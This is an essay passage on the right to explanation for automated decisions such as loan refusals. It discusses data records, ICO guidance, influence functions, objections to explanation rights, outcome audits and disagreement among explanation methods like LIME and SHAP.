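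A good rule can also produce a wrong decision in a particular case, as with the applicant whose file still lists two debts that they have paid off. The lender has a sound reason to count open debts, but a high-level description of its rules would not alert the applicant to the error. Vredenburgh would have the lender explain why the rule applies to the case and rely on experts to spot mistakes, but does not require much detail about the actual process. Górski's version handles this case better because it begins with the facts in the file.

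Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, argue that if an institution consistently uses a model that pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, all the resulting decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions. This is plausible for an applicant who was refused on correct figures but would have repaid. Every lender makes such mistakes, and the applicant was treated the same as everyone else. It is much less plausible for the applicant with the outdated file, because the lender applied its rule to debts that don't exist.

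The remaining difficulty is that a model has no motives. Babic and colleagues use this against LIME and SHAP, which they think are meant to provide motivating reasons but cannot. However, a faithful explanation can give a cause that is not anyone's motive, as the lender's sum does for the score of 50. So the lack of motives is no reason to give up on faithful explanations, although they may be hard to obtain for a large model.

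Even if machines cannot supply reasons, as some writers conclude, the people who use them can. Kolářová and Schmude stress that every such system contains human choices, including whether to use a model and what it should predict. At the invented lender, somebody decided to record credit history and somebody set the threshold at 60. They can explain what they were trying to achieve and defend it. But if their defence is that people with short histories repaid less often, it depends on which past borrowers they looked at, and they would need records of how they built the model to support it.

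## What an explanation should say about data and training

The invented lender defends its treatment of credit history by saying that past borrowers with short histories repaid less often. An applicant could reasonably ask who those borrowers were, when they borrowed, and what the lender counted as a failure to repay. The formula does not contain the answers, which depend on choices somebody made while building it. Some writers think an explanation is incomplete until it covers those choices.

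### Complicated rules and strange rules

Selbst and Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that machine learning creates two problems that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous and entangled that nobody can work out in their head what it will do in a given case. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why those should be the rules. Secrecy and the need for expert knowledge also cause trouble, but institutions without computers can be just as secretive and technical.

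Four mathematical properties make a model easier to follow. In a linear model, each extra unit of a feature changes the output by the same amount. In a monotonic model, increasing a feature always moves the output in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a model with few dimensions uses few features. The lender's score does well on all four. The only jump comes from the threshold between scores of 59 and 60.

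A model can pass these tests and still be nonintuitive. Suppose the lender took three points off for applying after midnight. The sum would be easy to follow, but hardly anyone could explain what the hour has to do with repaying a loan. The person who asked SCHUFA about their flat had the same difficulty. A simpler model, a list of main factors or a counterfactual can address inscrutability by showing people something about what the rules are, but none of them explains why the rules are as they are. People may even first discover a strange rule by inspecting the model.

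People usually rely on intuition to get from what a model does to why it does it. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Anyone who knows the two diseases would see that something was wrong. Asthma patients in the data really had done better, but only because they watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got faster treatment. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, a doctor would have had no explanation for the link and no good reason to dismiss it.

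People can also find almost any explanation intuitive. In another well-known case, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. The mistake seems understandable, since wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the finding but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They concluded that the story would have been equally convincing if it had been the huskies.

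When a link is merely strange, engineers tend to keep it by default, while some lawyers would discard it. One company found, for example, that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in the job. The legal scholar Pauline Kim would forbid employers to use such a link if it disadvantages a protected group and nobody can explain it. Selbst and Barocas object that an unobserved trait may explain the link, and that machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns people would not have thought of. Restricting models to true causes would not eliminate strange links, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising.

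### A record of the choices

Selbst and Barocas argue that institutions should document how they built a model, which values and constraints shaped it and how, and how they use its output. One lender may want to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit, and a third to reach people whom other lenders overlook. The first two would train their models to predict different things, and the third might look for different data. How a lender uses its model matters as much as how the model was designed. One lender might automatically refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 50 percent, while a local credit union might have a loan officer review everyone between 40 and 60 percent. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people who would accept an excessive interest rate.

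Selbst and Barocas imagine a lawsuit to show what such a record would add. A lender's model uses data from social media, journalists find that it disadvantages black applicants, and some of them sue. When asked in court why social media should matter, the engineer can say only that the data show a connection. If the law demanded an intuitive link, the lender would lose at that point. With a record, the engineer might show that the model had disadvantaged black applicants more when the team tried it without social media, or that more intuitive features worked equally well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas don't think either answer would necessarily win the case, and they find the one about cost harder to judge, but the court would have something to assess. The applicants would benefit too, because they could see which alternatives the lender had considered and rejected.

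Developers already have standard formats for documenting data and models. A datasheet explains why someone assembled a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses it suits. A model card describes a finished model, including its intended use and how well it performs for different groups. These records are most convincing if developers write them while making the choices they describe, because a lender that writes down its reasons only after a complaint could invent them.

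The institution could publish the record before using the model, as American agencies do with environmental impact statements, or keep it private until a court or regulator demands it. The GDPR takes roughly the second approach. Companies must assess the impact of high-risk data processing in advance and consult the authority if the assessment indicates a high risk to people's rights, but they need not publish the assessment. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain both strange and hard to judge even with full records.

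### What a lender could disclose

Suppose the invented lender has kept good records. It could then disclose six things, each of which answers a different question.

| Disclosure | The applicant's question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's data and their source | Are the facts about me right? | Income comes from a payslip, and debts and credit history from a credit agency's file |
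| The people in the training data, and the years | Whose behaviour counts against me? | 20,000 people to whom the lender gave loans between 2016 and 2020 |
| The outcome predicted | What does the lender think I might do? | Fall three months behind within two years, which stands in for never repaying |
| The features, objective and threshold, with reasons | Why these rules and not others? | The aim was to reduce losses; savings were too hard to verify; a threshold of 50 had let through too many defaults |
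| Error rates for similar people | How often is the model wrong about people like me? | Known for borrowers who got loans, unknown for those refused |
| The people who decided to use the model | Who is responsible? | The head of lending, with a named team for reviews |

The source of the data matters because an applicant needs to know where to correct a mistake. If the credit agency's file still lists two debts the applicant has paid off, correcting only the lender's records may leave the error in the agency's file for the next lender to find.

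The second answer has a serious gap, because the lender has repayment data only for people it gave loans to. The gap widens when the lender retrains the formula on loans it made under the current rules. Someone with one year of credit history and no debts needs an income of at least 3,800 euros to reach 60. The new training data would therefore include nobody with that profile who earns 3,000 euros, and the formula would score such applicants based on how higher earners repaid.

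Exceptions can distort the data further, much as fast treatment did in the pneumonia case. If loan officers had approved a few people with short histories because those applicants had large savings, they would probably have repaid well. A model with no feature for savings would then learn that short histories are safer than they are. Errors that overstate risk tend to persist, because the lender never finds out that a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could find some of these errors by lending to a small random sample of people below the threshold, or by learning from a credit agency how refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere. Both cost money, and the first means accepting some losses.

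The predicted outcome can change the meaning of a refusal. *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) describes a job applicant, Nora, whom a company's algorithm rejects. Replacing staff is expensive, so the company has defined a good employee as one who stays a long time. Nora may think she was rejected as incompetent, when the algorithm predicted only that she would leave. Similarly, a lender that predicts profit could turn away someone who would repay the loan early and so pay little interest. That applicant is an excellent credit risk, and a refusal letter that mentioned only their income would mislead them.

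The fourth answer matters most to someone who objects to the rule itself. An applicant with 50,000 euros in savings could reply that a bank statement is not hard to verify. The record should also show whether the developers had other equally accurate models that would have approved this applicant, a situation known as predictive multiplicity.

Error rates have two weaknesses. First, a refused applicant needs to know how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid, and the lender cannot measure this from its own loans. Second, error rates are unreliable for small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard measures often indicate unfairness in small groups when the difference is mostly noise, and miss real differences in large ones. If 2 of 20 similar borrowers defaulted, the true rate could plausibly be from about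 1 to 32 percent. With 200 of 2,000, the range is roughly 9 to 11 percent. Groups get smaller as they are matched more closely to the applicant, so an explanation that gives a figure for "people like you" should also state the group's size. Ferrara proposes tests that also calculate the smallest difference detectable in a group of a given size.

Naming the head of lending as the person responsible does not explain the score, but it identifies someone who can defend the decision to leave out savings.

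### The British guidance

The most detailed official advice on such disclosures comes from the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The first version appeared in May 2020, and the later text, the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), lists six types of explanation: the reasons for the decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on people and society. Each type can include details of the individual outcome and of how the organisation designed and used the system.

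The "data explanation" covers both the individual outcome and the process. For the outcome, the organisation states which data it used about the person and where they came from. For the process, it describes the training data and their source, who chose them, how it checked their quality, how it divided them between training and testing, and what it did to make them representative and reduce bias. The ICO expects this to help people challenge a decision if the data were wrong or irrelevant, or if something relevant was missing. For example, an applicant could challenge a decision that left out their savings.

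The ICO also wants the data explanation to reassure people that the organisation made responsible choices. This can conflict with helping people challenge a decision. The invented lender could truthfully list every step it took to clean its data without mentioning that the data contain no refused applicants. Disclosing that gap would not reassure people, but it is the fact someone most needs to challenge the rule on credit history.

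The ICO presents *Explaining decisions made with AI*, its guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, as good practice, and it has never been a statutory code. After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, the guidance carried a notice that it was under review. The guidance was still online in mid-2026. The ICO published separate draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton reports in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). That draft will feed into a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026).

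Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, observed that work on explainable AI had so far neglected data, although the proposed AI Act contained strong requirements for data quality. They wanted explanation methods to show how the properties of a dataset affect the system trained on it. The Act's data requirements are now law, but the European Union has postponed them until December 2027.

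### How far back an explanation should go

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two conceptions of explanation. On the minimalist one, it is enough to tell a particular audience, in terms they understand, how the model reached its decision, usually by naming the features that mattered. A maximalist explanation also covers the mathematics and the training that produced the result. For Nora, it would answer five questions:

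1. Which of her features caused the rejection?
2. Which features were correlated with it?
3. Which statistical assumptions and which optimisation goal shaped the model?
4. What part did the particular training data play?
5. Which measurable features represented her in the first place?

Methods such as LIME and SHAP deal with the first two questions. Kasirzadeh thinks the others matter because each technical answer raises a moral question that people would otherwise miss. Given the answer to the fifth, Nora may ask why the company considered only what it could measure. Given the answer to the fourth, she may ask why data about other people should affect her prospects at all. The refused borrower could ask the same about strangers who defaulted in 2018. One statistical justification is that averages become reliable in large groups, which is why insurers can set premiums. But Kasirzadeh points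 out that this reliability applies to the group, and that it is hard to say why a high probability justifies a decision about one person in it.

Kasirzadeh admits that lay people may not understand the technical levels and does not require them for trivial decisions. The case for the maximalist conception is that an institution can shorten a full explanation more easily than it can extend a minimal one, and that companies might use minimal explanations to hide the main reason for a decision. This is a good argument for keeping full records, but it is less convincing as a guide to what Nora should be told. The equations used to train a neural network apply equally to her and to Aron, the similar candidate who got the job, so they cannot explain why the company chose him over her. They are relevant if she is asking why a statistical model decides at all.

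Some of what explains a decision lies outside the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, call for "socio-structural" explanations, which show how institutions, norms and inequalities contribute to an output. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary, who wrote an original and thoughtful paper, gets the A because hers was the best and the teacher had allowed only one. Ten other students could have written original and thoughtful papers without getting an A, so the quality of Mary's paper doesn't fully explain her grade. If the invented lender had money for a fixed number of loans and set its threshold accordingly, a refusal would likewise depend on who else had applied.

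Another of their examples is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, using past healthcare costs as a feature. It underestimates the risk for a racial group whose members have often been unable to afford care. A feature attribution would correctly show that low costs reduced the predicted risk. A reader would probably take this to mean that the patient was healthy, when the patient may have gone untreated. A credit history can mislead in the same way. Someone who moved to the country five years ago may have only five years on file, even if they reliably paid their debts before.

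Such explanations need evidence from outside the model, and people may dispute that evidence. Smart and Kasirzadeh discuss the philosopher Sally Haslanger's comparison of three explanations of why women earn less than men, which appeal to biology, individual choices and social structure. Nobody could choose between them using software that examines only a model. The structural explanation also concerns women as a group and may not fit a particular woman. This kind of explanation is therefore more useful to a lender deciding whether to count credit history than to one writing to a single applicant. The letter could still invite recent immigrants to send records from abroad.

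### Tracing a score to past cases

Kasirzadeh's fourth question, about the part the training data played, has a mathematical version. Training data attribution estimates how much each past case contributed to an output. The direct method is to delete one past borrower, train the model again and see how the applicant's score changes. With 20,000 borrowers, this would take 20,000 rounds of training. The influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates the change without retraining:

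change in score ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of past borrowers, z is the borrower to delete, and x is the applicant. The term ∇L(z) measures how the model's error on borrower z would change if each of the model's learned numbers, such as the points per debt, rose slightly, and ∇f(x) does the same for the applicant's score. H measures how steeply the average error over all borrowers rises as the learned numbers move away from their best values. H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, so a single borrower has more influence where the other borrowers only weakly constrain those numbers.

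A very simple model shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose a lender has ten past borrowers with short histories, seven of whom repaid, and predicts that everyone else with a short history has a 0.70 chance of repaying. Deleting one defaulter raises the prediction to 7/9, or about 0.78, a rise of 0.08. With half the squared error as the measure of error, ∇f(x) and H are both 1 and ∇L(z) is 0.70, so the formula gives a rise of 0.07. With a hundred borrowers, seventy of whom repaid, the estimated rise is 0.0070 and the true rise is 0.0071.

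The formula is less accurate for groups than for individuals. Adding the estimates for all three defaulters gives a rise of 0.21, but deleting the three from the data raises the prediction by 0.30, because only people who repaid are left. A regulator who used the formula to find out what one district's borrowers had contributed to the model could therefore get a misleading answer.

The formula is harder to apply to large models. It assumes that training has reached a single best set of numbers, which is reasonable for many simple credit models, but a neural network can end up with different numbers depending on where training started and the order of the cases. H also has a trillion entries for a model with a million learned numbers, so developers have to approximate it. Anyone who relies on these estimates for a large model should check some of them by retraining the model.

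Past cases also shape the advice people receive. If the lender's past borrowers had been different, a year of credit history might have been worth one point instead of two. The applicant would then score 45. Paying off both debts would bring the score to only 55, and the income needed would be 4,500 euros instead of 4,000.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2024) proposes a way to find the cases behind such advice. The method adapts Shapley's rule, which SHAP uses to divide credit among features, to divide it among past cases. It starts with an untrained model and adjusts it to one past case at a time. After each adjustment, it recalculates how hard it would be for the refused people to obtain a different decision, and attributes the change to the case it has just used. It repeats this many times with the cases in random order and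 averages the results. To save time, it uses the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" at each step instead of computing a full counterfactual.

The method can identify training cases that make advice more demanding on average, or that widen the gap between two groups, such as men and women. Artelt and Hammer suggest inspecting those cases and possibly deleting them. They check the rankings by removing the most influential 1 to 30 percent of the training cases and retraining. One of their datasets contains 1,000 German loan records.

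Inspection is a good idea, but deletion needs more care. If a past borrower's record is wrong, the lender should correct or remove it. If the borrower really did default, removing the record might make the advice easier to follow but the predictions worse. Some applicants would then get loans they could not repay.

### Who needs which details

These disclosures can compromise the privacy of people in the training data, and the risk is especially clear with attribution. A letter that identified the past borrower who counted most against an applicant would reveal that borrower's default to a stranger. Leaving out the name might not be enough in a small town. The ICO warns of this risk for several types of explanation and asks organisations to decide, and document, how much detail is safe. Totals and averages avoid most of the problem but can still expose people if the group is very small.

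Trade secrets are a weaker objection here. The lender can say which years its data cover without revealing its formula, and the ICO does not expect the explanations it recommends to disclose trade secrets in normal cases. Companies may still want to hide their strategy, but under EU law a court or authority decides how much they may withhold. This information also doesn't make it much easier for applicants to cheat, because they can't change the data on people who borrowed in 2018.

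Too much detail can also hide the information people need. The ICO's 2026 draft tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations" because they confuse people, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*. Most applicants could do little with the full record even if they understood it. An applicant with two real debts who wants a loan next year needs the formula and the threshold, while one who suspects that the training data were unrepresentative would need thousands of other people's records to prove it.

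One reply is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. The ICO distinguishes the people affected by a decision from the staff who pass it on and the auditors who check the system. In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons (2019) explain why auditors matter. They consider an institution accountable when it must justify its choices to someone with real powers of oversight and enforcement. A king who fears a rebellion may govern more carefully, but he is not accountable, because he does not have to justify his actions to his subjects. Isolated individuals have too little information and expertise to hold a lender to account, so Gillis and Simons want institutions to justify the design of their systems to regulators as well.

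At the invented lender, the applicant's letter could list the three figures with their sources and add a sentence such as "We based our rules on customers who borrowed from us between 2016 and 2020, and we estimate the chance of falling three months behind." Staff would also need to know which kinds of applicant have few examples in the data, so they can recognise an applicant the formula is likely to misjudge. The regulator would get the whole record, including the alternatives the developers rejected. The public could read a summary of the lender's aims and of who is missing from the data.

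This arrangement works only if someone examines the fuller record. Several respondents to the ICO's consultation on its original guidance complained that none of it was written from the point of view of the person receiving the decision (ICO, 2020). Applicants who get only the short version have to trust that a regulator has read the fuller record. The letter should at least tell them that this record exists and which authority can inspect it.

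## The case against demanding explanations

If a regulator can read the lender's full record and check its results, it is not obvious that every refused applicant also needs an explanation. Several philosophers think a general right to an explanation would be a mistake. Most of them share its defenders' aims, such as fair treatment and some control over one's own life, but doubt that explaining opaque models is a good way to achieve them.

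### Reasons that an opaque model does not have

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, says people want explanations so they can check whether a decision was fair, protect their autonomy, and judge whether a system harms society. For this they need to know which factors made a difference, meaning those without which the decision would have gone the other way. Taylor defines a satisfactory explanation as one that identifies such factors in a way that promotes transparency, lets people evaluate the decision and the system for fairness or social harm, or helps the person asking to protect their autonomy. It need not do all three.

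Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it rejected their mortgage application because they lack a long-term loan history. The applicant now knows what to work on, so the explanation supports their autonomy, but it does not settle whether the decision was fair. Loan history might count because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. Taylor considers the second basis arguably less fair and more likely to entrench inequality. To tell which basis the bank used, the applicant needs to know why loan history mattered.

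Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to explanations of algorithmic decisions. It may be impossible to identify which factors in a complex model made a difference to a decision. A model also has no reasons of its own, and the company behind it, which does have reasons, often keeps them secret. The right would also require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries. Taylor doesn't think this burden rules out the right, but it makes the right harder to defend.

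The alternative is to judge automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without finding out why. Taylor admits it is unclear how well this approach would protect fairness and autonomy.

The argument works better against some explanations than others. An applicant who only wants to know what to change doesn't need anyone's reasons, and a lender can test a proposed change by rerunning even a very complex model. Secrecy is also a different obstacle from complexity, because a law can require disclosure. Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons once it became more open.

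The bank could also investigate the loan history question without attributing reasons to its model. Suppose 93 percent of past borrowers with long histories repaid, against 87 percent of those with short ones. When the bank separates wealthy borrowers from poorer ones, it finds that 95 percent of the wealthy and 85 percent of the poorer repaid, whatever the length of their histories. The gap arose because 80 percent of people with long histories were wealthy, compared with 20 percent of those with short ones. Loan history was therefore standing in for wealth, which is what the applicant wanted to know. But the bank has to do this analysis, and an applicant without a right to an explanation can't require it to.

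### Superfluous, impossible or second best

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider three versions of the right. The first is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. The second rests on public reason, the idea that those who exercise power must justify it in terms that citizens could reasonably accept. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. In their view, each would either add nothing, demand something nobody can provide, or serve people's purposes less well than some other measure.

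The loan case illustrates each of these verdicts. The applicant whose file lists two debts they have already paid off needs to see the file, and European law already grants access to it, so a further right to an explanation may be superfluous. If the lender replaced its formula with a huge neural network, nobody might be able to explain faithfully why one applicant scored 50. For someone worried about discrimination, comparing approval rates across groups may be more useful than a description of the system.

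Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and scientific policy. Medicine is the usual comparison, and Taylor cites Alex London's point that doctors recommend many well-supported treatments without being able to explain why they work. The comparison is weaker for loans. A patient can rely on trials showing that a drug helps people with the same illness, and usually wants the same result as the doctor, but a refused applicant has no such assurance because the lender's interests differ from theirs.

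Karlan and Kugelberg concede that some unjustified decisions would be detected only with an explanation, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one. CK's dispute over the Austrian phone contract may have been such a case, because the good score the company disclosed to her could not explain the refusal.

A right to an explanation may still be needed even if such cases are rare, because nobody can identify them until an explanation reveals the mistake. Similarly, most convictions may be sound, but courts let people appeal without first proving that theirs is not. There is therefore still a reasonable case for a right wherever a mistake would be serious and an explanation is easy to provide, as it is for the invented lender.

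### When people already know what should count

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, accepts that a refused borrower should get an explanation. But Robbins argues that the need for an explanation comes from the decision, so it is a mistake to require one from AI in general. A parent would ask a child why she hit her brother, but needn't ask her to justify a spontaneous dance. Likewise, an AI system that recognises signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls can be useful without an explanation of its outputs. Robbins reports that one such system detected 93 percent of cases, against 73 percent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

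For decisions that do need explaining, Robbins describes a catch-22. Suppose a lender spends millions on making an opaque model explainable. The model rejects one applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. It accepts another for having low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. An employee can reject the first explanation and accept the second only by knowing which considerations are acceptable. But a lender that knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need the opaque model.

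This is a good argument for interpretable models, but it doesn't account for how much a lender can know without knowing the whole rule. The invented lender may be sure that income, debts and credit history are acceptable considerations but still need past cases to learn that a debt should subtract five points. People can also recognise a bad consideration without being able to list every good one beforehand. Robbins accepts that an explanation could draw attention to a new consideration, such as an eye colour that turns out to indicate a disease. Researchers could test the link and add it to an ordinary program.

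### The charge of a double standard

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords concluded that it was unacceptable to use AI that substantially affects someone's life unless it could explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Some philosophers call demands like this a double standard, because human decision-makers can't meet them either. A loan officer may be swayed within seconds by how well an applicant dresses. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent explanations afterwards. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, even when they try to be impartial.

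These critics may accept a right to explanation, but they want models held to the standard people already meet, which is usually a few sentences giving the main reasons. Doshi-Velez and her co-authors came to a similar conclusion when they reviewed American law.

Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh take the opposite view, that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. One argument for a higher standard is that giving reasons can change how people behave. A loan officer who tells one applicant that two debts are too many is under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. By contrast, a program's post hoc explanation has no effect on the model, whose next decision will be the same whether the explanation was true or false. Another argument is that one faulty model can affect every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer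 sees only some of them.

Other philosophers agree that human and machine decisions should meet the same standard, but conclude that both require explanations. They point out that no decision is purely automated, because people choose the data, set the thresholds and decide to use the system. They also imagine a doctor who phones a patient, says they need heart surgery, and refuses to say why. The patient has as strong a complaint as if a computer had made the recommendation, because in both cases someone has withheld information the patient needs to make an important decision about their own life.

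On this view, people have a right to an explanation when the matter is important to them and someone has the information or is responsible for providing it. The refused borrower's case meets both conditions. This view seems the best reply to the charge of a double standard, because the opacity of human decision-makers is at least as good a reason to ask more of them as to ask less of machines. But it supports a right to honest and useful reasons, not to a complete account of a model's calculations.

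### Explanation and accuracy

A newer objection, about the quality of decisions, comes from a 2026 article by Cordasco and Véliz in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest in self-advocacy, and they examine whether that interest can support the right. To serve it, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance.

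Choosing which first novels to publish is plausibly a decision of this kind. An experienced editor may recognise a good book without being able to list what makes it good. If she had to give reasons that any outsider could check, she might rely on the author's qualifications or the popularity of the genre, and choose worse books. Cordasco and Véliz find the same problem in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to such full explanations, because requiring them would systematically make decisions worse. When people are owed a full explanation, it is because of legality, fairness or trust.

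This argument may apply only partly to ordinary loans. The hypothetical lender has already decided to predict whether someone will fall three months behind within two years. It still has to discover which features predict that, but it can test a simple formula against a complex model and measure how much accuracy it would lose by using the formula. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several studies, including one on fraud detection, that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. These findings don't refute a claim about open-ended decisions, but they do mean that a lender should have to demonstrate the loss before using it as an excuse.

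### Accurate models and good decisions

Buijsman also argues that critics of explanation focus too much on a model's accuracy, because a person usually makes the final decision in important cases and may use the model badly. In one experiment, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time alone and 53.9 percent with help from a system that was 86 percent accurate, largely because they kept their first answer in 72 percent of the cases where the system disagreed with them. In another, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given a system that was 85 percent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those given one that was 75 percent accurate.

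These results count against judging a system by its model's accuracy. They count less against Taylor, who wants to look at the outcomes of decisions, which include any mistakes staff make. They also don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common types of explanation have brought little or no improvement in experiments, though some designed to make a system's answers easier to check have done better. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still produced better results overall, there would be no outcome-based argument against it.

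The rest of the case is about procedure. Even if two procedures led to the same outcomes, it would matter whether people could influence those outcomes. A court lets defendants present evidence even when it could reach the right verdict without hearing from them. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but Buijsman points out that it does little to help someone challenge a single decision.

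Buijsman doesn't want to ban opaque models. One health insurer used AI to pay high-scoring claims automatically and had employees assess the rest without AI. Every customer whose claim was rejected could therefore get an explanation from the person who rejected it. The invented lender could do the same by approving everyone who scores 60 or more and having an employee decide the other cases without seeing the score.

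This would cost more, and the employee might guess that the model had scored the applicant poorly. Critics of the double standard would also point out that the employee's stated reasons could be a rationalisation. But the applicant could question the employee, correct a mistake about their debts and ask for another decision, which is more than they can do with an unexplained score.

### What an audit can show one refused person

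An outcome audit examines the results of many decisions, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, along with notice to candidates. Audits can find problems that no explanation of a single case would reveal. Robbins gives the example of a system that detects skin cancer from pictures of moles but performs poorly on dark skin. Testing the system on different groups would expose the problem, but even a perfect list of the system's considerations would not, because skin colour is not one of them.

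Suppose an audit of the invented lender covers 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The lender approved 600 in the first group and 420 in the second, so the second group's approval rate is 70 percent of the first's. A refused applicant from the second group has good grounds for suspicion and might join others in a complaint. If the lender changes its rule, people who would never have complained benefit too.

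To match the first group's approval rate, the lender would have to approve 180 more people from the second group, or 31 percent of the 580 it refused. The audit doesn't identify those 180 people, so it doesn't show that this applicant should have got the loan.

A good result can be just as uninformative for one person. Suppose the lender approved 600 people in each group, but refused ten more in each because their files wrongly listed debts they had paid off. Correcting the files would raise both figures to 610. The approval rates are equal either way, so comparing the groups would miss all twenty mistakes. Checking repayment records wouldn't help, because these people never received loans. An auditor could find the mistakes by comparing a sample of files with bank statements, but that means examining how the lender reached its decisions as well as their outcomes.

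Access to their own file could be enough for these twenty people, since the lender uses only three features. Someone whose file contained 250 entries would also need to know which ones had affected the decision. Even then, an explanation might not be enough. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that a person told that their risk score was 0.73 still can't verify it, test alternatives or produce evidence against it.

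The lender that failed its audit could find out whom its old rule had harmed by choosing a fairer rule and rescoring every applicant it had refused. If it then told each person who passed that they had been refused because of the old rule, it would be explaining individual decisions.

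## Whether explanation methods report what moved the model

An explanation of an individual decision is useful only if it is faithful to what determined the output. The invented lender can ensure this by sending out its formula. A lender with a large neural network has to rely on post hoc explanations, often from LIME or SHAP. Much of the research testing these methods dates from 2022 and 2023 and used small models and standard datasets. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mainly added to the theory.

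### Different methods, different reasons

Data scientists often run several methods on the same decision and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial according to one method and against it according to another. The interviewees compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They rarely compared the numbers, which are on different scales.

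The team then measured these kinds of disagreement for six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature. One test used a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for a simpler statistical model.

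For news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of explanation methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored regions, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

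Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. For the invented lender, LIME puts income first, while SHAP puts credit history first if the comparison is with the average applicant. Both results follow exactly from the formula, because LIME measures how the score responds to a change and SHAP measures how the applicant differs from someone else. If a letter names only "the main reason", the applicant can't tell which of these the lender calculated.

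A fairer comparison gives every tool the same question, as Blattner and Spiess (2023) did for consumer lending in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They worked with FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology. The team built a range of credit models and applied tools from seven companies and several open-source tools. According to FinRegLab, the team then checked, among other things, whether the tools gave consistent information about the same model. This check is useful, but tools that share a method can agree and still be wrong because they share its errors.

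A shorter paper from the project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated tools for finding less discriminatory alternative models can improve measures of fairness. This helps future applicants, but it does not explain why the existing model rejected someone.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. A lender using such a model would less often have to choose between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement is weak evidence that either is faithful to the model.

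### When the explainer has something to gain

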